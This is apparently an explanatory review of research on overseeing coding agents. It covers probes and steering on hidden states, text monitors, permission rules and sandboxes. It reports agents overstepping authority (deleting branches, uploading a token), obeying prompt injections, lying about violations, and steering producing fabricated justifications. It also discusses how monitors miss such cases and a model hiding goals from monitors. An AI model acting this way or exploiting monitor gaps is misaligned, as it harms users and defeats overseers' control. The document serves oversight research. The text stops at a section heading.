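# Overseeing coding agents by reading and steering their choice of action inside the model

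## How a coding agent chooses an action, and what can be seen inside the model

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and reads, edits and executes code through tools. The model itself only produces text. On its own, it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember an earlier session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, lists the available tools, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs roughly 100 lines of Python.

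Many agents have write access, meaning permission to change things outside the model, such as files, repositories, databases or accounts, so a wrong request can delete work or publish a secret. Every request starts as numbers inside the model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could often read the choice of tool from those numbers before the model wrote it, and could sometimes change it. Whether this helps people supervise an agent at work depends on what the agent is choosing.

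### One decision, from prompt to execution

A coding agent asked to fix a failing test could read the test file, edit the code, run a shell command or push a change to a shared repository. The harness first assembles a prompt. In SuperCoder, the agent described in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), each prompt contains the standing instructions, tool descriptions and message history. The model is stateless (Fu, Wei and colleagues, *Code as Agent Harness*, 2026), meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to include the history every time.

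The model receives its list of tools as text, like the rest of the prompt. For open models, Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide explains that developers supply each tool as a function or a structured description, which a template writes into the prompt. A typical list includes `read_file`, `edit_file`, `write_file` and `bash`, which runs shell commands. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the rules that accompany one such list. Under these rules, the agent must read a file before editing it, and a permission layer will refuse destructive shell commands. Bigger harnesses show the model only part of the list. Claude Code has 43 tools but shows the model a core set and a search tool, so the model must choose to search before it can choose a less common tool.

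The model then makes a forward pass, running the prompt through its layers once. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that token alone. The vector for one token at one layer is called the hidden state. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models from the inside, calls the running sum of these additions to a token's vector the residual stream.

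The hidden state at the last prompt token matters most for action selection. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this is the only one in the prompt that can draw on all of it, including the request, the tool list and the test log. The model uses the final-layer hidden state at this position to compute a score for every possible next token, and the first output token comes from those scores. The decision point is the moment when the prompt is complete and the model has not yet begun to write the next action.

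The first output token may begin either an explanation or a tool call. The format of a tool call varies by model family. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* describes a tag followed by JSON (a common format for structured data) for many Qwen models, and something like a Python list for Llama 4. The model then writes the tokens of the tool name, such as `bash`, and of the arguments, such as `pytest tests/test_login.py`. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can draw on everything written so far. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting reaches the decision point at the end of that text.

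Writing a tool call changes nothing outside the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other code runs. The harness parses the call, applies its permission rules, executes the command and appends the output to the history. This loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad loop in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The details vary more. For example, Pi, a deliberately small harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, runs none of the calls in a message cut off by the length limit, because half-written arguments can still look valid.

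### Whether, which, and with what arguments

To choose an action, a coding agent decides whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to give it. For the failing test, an agent that has not yet seen the file should call a tool before it offers a diagnosis. `read_file` is a better first choice than `edit_file`, and the path must be correct. An agent can make the first two decisions correctly and still do damage by giving the tool the wrong arguments.

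The parts also differ in length. Calling a tool and naming it takes a few tokens, but the arguments can take hundreds because the argument of an edit is the new code.

With a shell tool, the danger of a call depends mostly on its arguments. `ls build` lists a folder and `rm -rf build` deletes it, but both are calls to `bash`, so a monitor that predicts only the tool name cannot distinguish them. In Mini-SWE-Agent, `bash` is the only tool, so the name carries no information. Adding specialised tools does not fix this if the agent can still use the shell. SuperCoder has a `git` tool as well as `bash`, and an agent could push code through either. This is a problem for the internal methods, because Wu and colleagues were able to switch tool names but failed to control the value of an argument.

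Harness developers already write permission rules about the text of the command. In a Codex CLI rule that Barbaste and colleagues reproduce, commands that begin with `git status` run without prompting the user, but the rule doesn't cover `git push`. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, blocks twelve command patterns on the user's own machine even when the user has turned approvals off. One is `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine. Before checking a command against another 47 patterns, Hermes undoes tricks such as splitting the command with quotation marks.

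The text of a command does not always show whether it is safe. A rule that lets an agent run Python lets it do whatever Python can do, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as equivalent in practice to allowing any shell command. An agent can also write a dangerous script with `write_file` and then run it with a command that looks harmless. In other cases, safety depends on facts outside the call. A `git push` that is routine when the repository is private is a leak when it is public, so Anthropic has its automated checker look up the destination before the push runs.

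### Reading and changing the hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many examples with known outcomes, for instance moments just before a `bash` call and moments just before a `read_file` call. The researcher records the hidden state each time and fits the probe to those records, leaving the model itself untouched. A linear probe for two outcomes has this form:

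p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that a `bash` call comes next. Computing the sum takes almost no time compared with a forward pass. But a good probe shows only that the information is present, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may not use it. A probe for `bash` might succeed just by detecting that the user mentioned a terminal.

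Steering intervenes. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the hidden state while the model runs:

h ← h + α d

Here, d is the direction of the push and α is its strength. To get d, Wu and colleagues average the hidden states from two or three requests that need one tool, do the same for a second tool, and subtract the first average from the second. Steering doesn't change the model's weights. A push that is too weak has no effect, and a strong one can garble the text or turn correct decisions into wrong ones. These newly wrong decisions are the intervention's collateral damage. To limit it, a developer can add a gate, which is a classifier that determines whether to apply steering to each input.

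Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model influence its choice of action. They run the model on two prompts, such as one that calls for an edit and one that calls for reading a file. They then copy a hidden state, or the output of a single component, from the first run into the same place in the second. If this makes the model more likely to edit, the copied activation helps determine the choice. Patching gives much stronger causal evidence than a probe, but it requires a new forward pass for every activation tested, and Zhang and colleagues note that the intervention can introduce artefacts.

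Probes and steering vectors require somebody to know beforehand what to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. Each number in a hidden state tends to be involved in several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the hidden state into a list typically 16 to 128 times as long, in which only a few entries are active, and then reconstructs the original from that list. People read the texts that activate an entry, called a feature, and try to label it. The labels are interpretations, the reconstruction is imperfect, and training these networks for many layers of a large model takes a lot of compute.

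All four methods need access to hidden states. A company that rents a model through a service returning only text cannot apply them without the provider's help. It can still use a text monitor, which is a model or rule that judges the agent from its visible output, reasoning or tool calls.

### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors of either kind produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor with a fairly high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

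When bad actions are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports on a text monitor that missed 17% of 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised and had a false positive rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 calls, a monitor with those rates would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and stop about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false.

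Coverage is the share of an agent's possible unsafe actions that a control can detect or change. A probe might catch every wrong tool name and still have poor coverage if most of the damage an agent could do comes from the arguments it passes to `bash`.

### Where unsafe actions come from, and when a control can act

Some unsafe actions are honest errors. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to the structure of a production database. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior, in which an agent understands the goal but oversteps its authority, from plain mistakes, such as treating a shared branch as its own. Neither involves hostile reasoning that a monitor could detect. If a model mistakes a production database for a test copy, its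 hidden state may well look like it would during routine work on a test copy.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment. In the running example, the test log could contain an instruction to send the agent's credentials to an unfamiliar address. The model receives the log and the user's request in the same prompt, and the attacker wants it to follow the log instead of the user. Simon Willison, an independent commentator on AI tools, worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

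The remaining possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates each model for such behavior before release. Such a model could also write reassuring explanations. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its monitor so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action.

A control can act before the model chooses an action, by changing what the model reads or which tools it has. Claude Code scans tool results for signs of injection and adds a warning to suspicious ones. OpenCode, an open-source harness, hides a tool from the model if its permissions block every use of it. Probing or steering at the last prompt token happens at the end of this stage, before the model has generated any of the tool call.

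The whole call can be inspected after the agent chooses it and before it runs. Permission rules, text monitors and human approval all operate at this stage. A sandbox (an isolated environment) also limits what a command can reach once it runs.

After an agent has acted, a user can only try to repair any damage. OpenCode takes snapshots of the project at each step so that a user can go back, but a snapshot can't recover a secret that has left the machine. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a separate check, partly because those edits can be reviewed through version control.

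A reading at the decision point therefore comes early enough to stop any of these actions, but the model has not yet written the arguments. A probe can also run on later tokens as the model writes the command, which is still before the harness executes it.

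## The argument for overseeing the choice inside the model

A coding agent with permission to run `git push` can use it to publish a bug fix or a list of customers. A supervisor wants to block the customer list without delaying the bug fix. The argument for looking inside the model is that its hidden state may already reflect the difference when the agent chooses the call, so a monitor could act before the harness runs the command.

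The argument depends on six premises, and a different kind of study bears on each.

| Premise | Studies that can test it |
|---|---|
| The choice exists in the hidden state before the model writes the call. | Activation patching, and rerunning an agent many times from one point to see whether its action varies |
| A monitor can read the choice. | Probes scored on unfamiliar tasks, beside a classifier that gets the same text |
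| Changing the hidden state changes the call. | Steering experiments that follow the agent to the end of its run |
| Both work for the distinction that matters, between authorised and unauthorised use of the same tool. | Matched tasks in which the agent makes the same call, once with permission and once without |
| Both work at deployment scale and under pressure. | Counts of false alarms per task on ordinary traffic, and tests with attackers or training that work against the monitor |
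| Internal oversight adds something to controls outside the model. | Inside and outside controls tried on the same cases, separately and together |

A few results show how demanding these premises are. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used activation patching on pairs of prompts, one asking the model to carry out a task and the other asking it to analyse the task. Copying the layer-24 hidden state at the last prompt token from the first prompt into the second made a tool call the model's top prediction on every held-out pair. For those prompts, the choice existed before the model wrote anything.

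An agent that reasons before acting may not have chosen its action when the reasoning starts. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agents up to the moment they first read a prompt injection, then reran each one several times from there. With reasoning turned off, 91% of the variance in whether Qwen3-8B obeyed the injection lay between starting points, so the outcome was largely settled once the model had read the injection. With reasoning on, the figure was 62%. On the banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning settled 55% of what was still undecided. A probe at the last prompt token cannot read a choice the model has not yet made. In these tests, probes on hidden states also did not detect the decision earlier than text classifiers did.

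A choice may also be readable without being useful for oversight. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a step needs a tool, and the probe flagged about 258 of 343 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B failed to call one. This could help an agent finish its work, but the probe doesn't detect whether a call is dangerous.

Correcting a single action may not be enough. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) steered an agent whenever a probe predicted that its next action would be unauthorised. On the model Gemma-4, steering a single turn cut violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5% of the test cases, but 70% of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns. The conversation that had led the agent towards the violation was still in its prompt. Screening every action worked better, cutting violations over the episode from 68% to 15%.

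### Rare dangers, long runs and shared mistakes

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, which gives 100 unsafe calls and 999,900 safe ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the unsafe calls and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking a day's alarms at one minute each takes about 168 hours. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one safe call in 11,000.

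It takes a lot of data to set a threshold that strict. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number m of independent harmless cases that can certify a false positive rate α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, m is 59 for a 5% rate and about 33,000 for a 0.009% rate. The formula guarantees nothing about recall. Gao also tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Each case covered ten attempts, which made the test harsher than one on single runs. Other thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test data, so calibration did not transfer well even within one benchmark.

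*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using probes as a first stage that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive monitor. If the second monitor dismissed 99% of the false alarms above and kept 90% of the real ones, the company would catch 81 unsafe calls a day with about 100 false alarms, which is workable. But the second monitor would receive only cases the probe flagged, and it may be less accurate on those than on ordinary traffic.

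Steering has to be even more reliable per step, because an agent takes many steps. If an intervention has a 1% chance of spoiling a good decision at each step, and the chances are independent, the share of 100-step runs with at least one spoiled decision is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Long runs are not unusual. Tasks in the *APEX-Harm* benchmark (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) average 57 turns, and at the same rate, 44% of runs that long would be disturbed. Limiting disturbances to 5% of 100-step runs would require an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

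Gao shows that without the independence assumption, the share of disturbed 100-step runs could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on whether the errors are concentrated in the same few runs or spread across all of them. A disturbed run does not necessarily fail, since the agent may notice and try again. Only direct audits of steered decisions can measure the damage.

False alarms build up over a run in the same way. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) trained a probe to warn when an agent was about to reveal a secret to another agent that kept asking for it. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, at a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls. But a rule that halted an episode at the first alarm would have stopped most benign episodes.

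Combining two monitors seems to offer a way out. If each misses 10% of unsafe calls, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. This is right only if their errors are independent. In general, the share that both miss is:

0.01 + 0.09ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.5, both monitors miss the same 5.5%. At ρ = 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second monitor catches nothing extra. If either monitor can stop a call and each has a 1% false positive rate, the combined false positive rate can still reach 2%.

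A text monitor and a probe may well fail together, because the model computes its hidden states from the same text the monitor reads. A forged line in a test log could mislead both. Gao compared monitors that used only visible text with joint monitors that also used hidden states. Adding hidden states raised recall for high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. But for injected instructions in an agent's tool results, the joint monitor caught exactly the same cases as the text-only monitor at the threshold set for 10% false alarms.

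### Controls that hold whatever the agent intends

The strongest rival view is that supervisors can restrict what the agent is able to do, and so don't need to know what it is about to choose. If the agent has no credentials for the production database, it cannot delete that database, whether it is confused, following an attacker's instructions or pursuing a goal of its own. A sandbox without network access prevents uploads in the same way. These controls work with closed models, and they don't require developers to train a probe or to recalibrate a threshold when they update the model.

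In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) argues for managing coding agents much as companies manage large engineering teams, with access control, network policies and coding rules that tools enforce. A type checker can reject an agent's code even though the agent may ignore instructions in its prompt. In Winninger's prototype, the agent works in a virtual machine, can reach only a short list of internet domains and has a read-only view of the original repository. A person decides which of the agent's changes to merge back into that repository.

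Winninger also claims that strict rules make an agent's code easier to check, and tested this in a small experiment presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. The experiment used a Python program of about 500 lines, a miniature pipeline for evaluating language models. Winninger specified 11 backdoors by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 write them. One sent results to an outside web address, and another returned fake scores after 100 calls. The program's ordinary tests detected none of them. A small open model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed the code one function at a time in several passes, each with its own question, such as whether the code matched its description or had undeclared side effects.

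The experiment varied the code and the use of a documentation tool. Both versions of the code did the same job with the same function names, but the constrained version had stricter automated checks, more precise types, immutable data structures, and a separation between pure computation and code with side effects. It also stated the program's rules beside the functions they governed, while the ordinary version kept them in a central file. The documentation tool, about 200 lines long, showed the reviewer the signatures and descriptions of related code.

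| Code and tools | Backdoors caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, no documentation tool | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary code, documentation tool | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained code, no documentation tool | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained code, documentation tool | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that were correct. Either change alone helped the reviewer catch three more backdoors. The benefit came from catching backdoors that broke a rule covering the whole program or were spread across several files. For example, one backdoor counted results wrongly unless the data arrived in sorted order. The reviewer caught it only in the constrained code, where the description required any order to work. The reviewer never caught one backdoor, which silently skipped certain records.

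Eleven backdoors are too few to support a strong conclusion. The best setup caught ten, including all six that the baseline caught. If the two setups were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, all four disagreements would favor the same setup one time in eight. Even if the backdoors were a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to almost 100% for the best setup and from 23% to 83% for the baseline. The direction of the effect also depended on the reviewer's prompt. With an earlier prompt that covered everything in a single pass, the reviewer caught five of eight backdoors in the baseline and four of eight in the best setup. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary.

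The constrained version changed the types, the checks and the location of the rules all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Most of the benefit may have come from writing the rules next to the code. More importantly, Winninger chose backdoors that the automated checks did not stop, so the experiment tests whether strict code is easier to review but does not test the larger claim that enforced rules restrain an agent. Winninger also did not compare the reviewer with a monitor of hidden states.

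Better evidence for binding controls comes from systems that check each call just before it takes effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, places this check at an enforcement point between the model and the tool. *APEX* (2026), a defence against prompt injection (not the APEX-Harm benchmark), uses a model to turn the user's request into a contract before the agent reads any untrusted content. The contract lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources of each argument. In one example, a poisoned tool result leads the agent to add an extra recipient to an email. The system refuses to send the email because the address could not have come from a permitted source. APEX also plants decoy values in untrusted content, so a call that contains one must have used information it should not have used.

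APEX reduced the attack success rate to 0% on five of six benchmarks and to 0.56% on the sixth. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, 17% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks with APEX (86.6%) as without it (88.7%). Attacks adapted to APEX also failed on the three benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. However, the guarantee covers only actions that pass through registered tools, and it depends on reading the user's request correctly.

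### Good and bad uses of one permission

The reply to the rival view is that a task often requires the same permission that makes harm possible. An agent needs permission to push in order to publish a fix, but a rule that allows good pushes also allows many bad ones. APEX reduces this problem by checking arguments as well as actions, but doesn't eliminate it. If a user asks for a reply to an email thread that an attacker partly wrote, the action and its sources are all permitted, but the reply can still be harmful. The problem is likely to be worse for code, because a contract written in advance can allow an edit to a file but can hardly specify the new code.

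Yang and colleagues measured how serious the gap can be. In some of their tests, the user asked an agent to run a helper script that an attacker had replaced with a malicious one. The agent had explicit permission to run it. Averaged over 12 recent models, these attacks succeeded 81% to 84% of the time, and attacks through a general-purpose script from the attacker succeeded 73% of the time. Some of the leaks went to shared folders or calendars that the agent needed for its work, so cutting off the internet would not have stopped them.

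External monitors can also fail to make the same distinction. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that check which part of the prompt drove an action. When a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number, and the tool's answer then drives the payment just as an injected instruction would. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and left the action unchanged. The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and on average it moved further than when they changed the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying somebody else.

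Reading hidden states would be very useful if it separated these cases, and Fayyazi and colleagues tested this most directly. They built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact that decided whether an action was allowed, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. They then trained a probe to distinguish forbidden actions from the same actions when they were allowed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.916 on new scenarios, so the hidden state carries information about authorisation. But a trained text classifier scored 0.945 on the same comparison, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.949.

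This ability depends on the training data. Raghav's probe learned from leaking and non-leaking calls, without examples of permitted disclosures. It mostly learned to predict disclosure, so it also raised alarms when the agent had permission to share the value. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found a similar problem with injected instructions. Probes trained to separate unsafe runs from the rest learned different things across three model families, and in one family the probe detected only that an injection was present. Comparing agents that obeyed an injection with agents that saw one and refused gave a usable signal in all three families.

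Even a well-trained probe can detect only what the model represents. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that theirs reads the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. When an injection carried the user's name, the agents mistook it for a real request and the probe did not flag it. After the researchers recalibrated the probe on 29 tasks that included such attacks, it could detect them, and gating with it cut attack success on Gemma-4 from 11.7% to 5.7%. An agent that unknowingly runs a replaced helper script is in much the same position, and reading its mistaken belief accurately would not reveal the danger.

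There is also a limit in principle. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far, A the hidden state, and Y whether the action turns out to be unsafe. For a given model, O determines A completely, so, as Gao points out:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The hidden state gives no information about the outcome beyond what is in the full text, because a text monitor with unlimited computing power could run a copy of the agent and compute the same activations. So if the full text doesn't contain enough information to tell good uses of a permission from bad ones, adding the hidden states won't supply it.

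Outside controls, by contrast, can use facts missing from the text, as Anthropic's checker does when it looks up the destination of a push.

The remaining argument is practical, and it is reasonable. Real monitors have limited computing power and often see only part of the text. Anthropic's text monitor, for instance, does not see the agent's explanations, so hidden states could provide information it lacks. The clearest advantage of a probe is that it uses little time and computation. In the tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, the probe's calculation took at most 19 microseconds per action, while the monitor that read the agent's reasoning took 33 seconds per call and used between 4 and 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. A probe could therefore screen every action and select which ones need a slower check. When the researchers steered Gemma-4 on the first alarm and sent later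 alarms to a simulated approver, violations fell from 70% to 9% of episodes, and the agent completed as much authorised work as before. With gpt-oss-20b, the same arrangement reduced violations only from 78% to 60%.

Hidden states may also be harder to disguise than written reasoning. Fayyazi and colleagues told agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning, then tried to predict which agents would later lie about a violation. The probe's AUROC was 0.81, against 0.65 for the untrained monitor that read the reasoning. A trained text classifier reached 0.78, so here too the probe had a much smaller advantage over a trained monitor than over an untrained one. The researchers did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe.

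## Experiments that read a tool choice before the call is made

A probe learns to reproduce its labels, so what it measures depends on where they come from. For example, just before the agent with the failing test takes its next action, a researcher can label the moment "tool needed" if the reference solution opens the test file at that point. The researcher can also label the same moment "no tool called" if the model writes a diagnosis from memory instead. Labels based on what the task needs differ from labels based on what the model does when the agent makes a mistake, which is when a supervisor most wants a reading.

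Recent experiments have used both kinds of label. *Beyond the Black Box* (Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays) took its labels from reference solutions, while *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) took them from the model's own actions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained separate probes for whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect wrong calls, and *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tried to detect when one call depends on another.

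| Study | What the probe predicts | Hidden states it reads | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsat and Shater | Whether the step needs a tool | Average over the last 32 tokens before the action, at four or six layers | Next action in the reference solution |
| Tatsat and Shater | Whether the next call is low, medium or high risk | Average over the last 32 tokens before the action, at four or six layers | Keywords that sort tools into tiers |
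| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model will call a tool | One token just before the reasoning, and others during it, at about every fourth layer | What the model went on to do |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the model needs a tool | Each of the last 20 tokens of the question, at every layer | Whether the model fails at least once in ten tries without the tool |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the model will call a tool | Each of the last 20 tokens of the question, at every layer | What the model went on to do |
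| Yeats and colleagues | Whether a call is wrong | Last token of the finished call, at every fifth layer | The benchmark's automatic checker |
| Sun and Kazakov | Whether one call's output feeds a later call | The token that ends each of the two calls, averaged over seven layers | Text from the output that reappears in the later arguments |

### Whether a step needs a tool, and how risky the call is

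Tatsat and Shater used recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. They split each run into steps and gave the model only what came before a given step. Public sparse autoencoders turned the model's hidden states into features, and a linear probe made its prediction from 200 to 2,000 of these features.

The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of held-out steps with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% with Google's Gemma 3 27B. About half the steps needed a tool, so a probe that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. On GPT-OSS, the probe found 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not.

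When GPT-OSS ran on held-out episodes, its behavior matched the reference at 78.6% of steps, slightly more often than the probe did. The probe can still help because the two make different mistakes. GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the calls it needed but made an unnecessary call at only 7.7% of the other steps. The probe flagged about three quarters of the skipped calls. If the probe also raised false alarms at its usual rate of 23%, a little over half of its alarms would correspond to calls the model had skipped.

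The risk probe seems more accurate, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But most calls are low risk, as the results for GPT-OSS show.

| Actual risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 876 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 69 |

The probe was right on 891 of these 987 calls. Always answering "low risk" would be right on 876, or 88.8%, so the probe got only 15 more right. On Gemma, always answering "low risk" would be right on 86.7% of calls.

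Accuracy is a poor measure here because the constant answer catches no dangerous calls. On GPT-OSS, the probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. Of the 20 it missed, it rated 17 low risk. It also rated 20 safer calls as high risk, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

The labels are a bigger problem because they depend only on which tool is called. Tatsat and Shater used keyword groups to sort the tools into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk ones. The high-risk tools include those that send email, delete accounts or run shell commands. A lookup table would give the "correct" risk as soon as the model wrote the tool's name, so the probe's only advantage is that it gives the risk slightly earlier. In a coding agent, this scheme would rate every shell command as high risk, whether it lists a folder or deletes it, and every `write_file` call as medium risk, whatever the file contained.

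The sparse autoencoder is meant to make alarms explainable. It partly succeeds for Gemma's risk probe, whose strongest features respond to usernames, passwords and logins. For GPT-OSS, the five features listed for the risk probe include "notable figures, formal declarations" and "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help an auditor much. Many of the strongest features for the tool-need probe respond to numbers, so that probe may partly be detecting numerical tasks.

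Tatsat and Shater also set the strongest features to zero and ran the tool-need probe again. Removing ten features changed the probe's output at four of ten steps on GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it at one of ten on Gemma. Tatsat and Shater did not test whether the models' own tool calls changed, so these results show only an effect on the probe. Sun and Kazakov, however, cite them as a causal effect on tool selection.

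The features also cost accuracy. On the held-out data, probes trained directly on hidden states did better on both tasks:

| Measure | GPT-OSS, features | GPT-OSS, hidden states | Gemma, features | Gemma, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-need accuracy | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk accuracy | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

Tatsat and Shater accept this loss in exchange for evidence that an auditor can inspect.

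They then tested the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls. The tool-need probe agreed with the reference at 87.7% of steps on GPT-OSS and 77.7% on Gemma. The error rates reported for the two models imply that about 88% of these steps needed a tool, so always answering "yes" would have done as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma one.

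The risk probe transferred worse, agreeing with the reference on 46.6% of calls for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. Probes on the raw hidden states reached only 52% to 53%. In one trading episode, the risk probe rated all five calls high risk, including two that only looked up information. It may have been responding to the subject of the conversation rather than to what each call would do.

### A decision before the reasoning starts

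Esakkiraja and colleagues asked whether reasoning models choose an action before they write out their reasoning. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on BFCL and on When2Call, an NVIDIA benchmark in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline.

Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Performance dipped early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. The early and final readings agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed a substantial minority of decisions.

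This seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues' finding that reasoning often determines whether an agent obeys an injected instruction, but the tasks differ. In When2Call, the request and the tool list often make it obvious whether any tool fits, so little depends on the reasoning. A classifier given only the prompt might therefore do well, but Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report one.

To test causation, they built a steering vector from the difference between cases with and without a tool call. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, it changed these shares of 100 held-out decisions in each direction:

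| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the model's tool choices, so the effect is not just the result of disturbing the model. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the tool-choice direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began.

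The model's reasoning often adapted to the steering. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In another example, steering stopped the model from searching for a hair salon in Pleasanton. Its reasoning became almost three times as long, and it ended by asking the user for the state.

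Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how the steered responses differed from the originals. When steering induced a call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on the type of change in 58 cases. In 53 of them, the steered response included invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the judges agreed in 27 cases, and in 18 of those the main change was longer and more hesitant reasoning.

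This means a text monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can be misled, because a fluent argument can accompany an action that had a different cause. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens in normal use, since the researchers supplied the cause themselves.

### The gap between needing a tool and calling it

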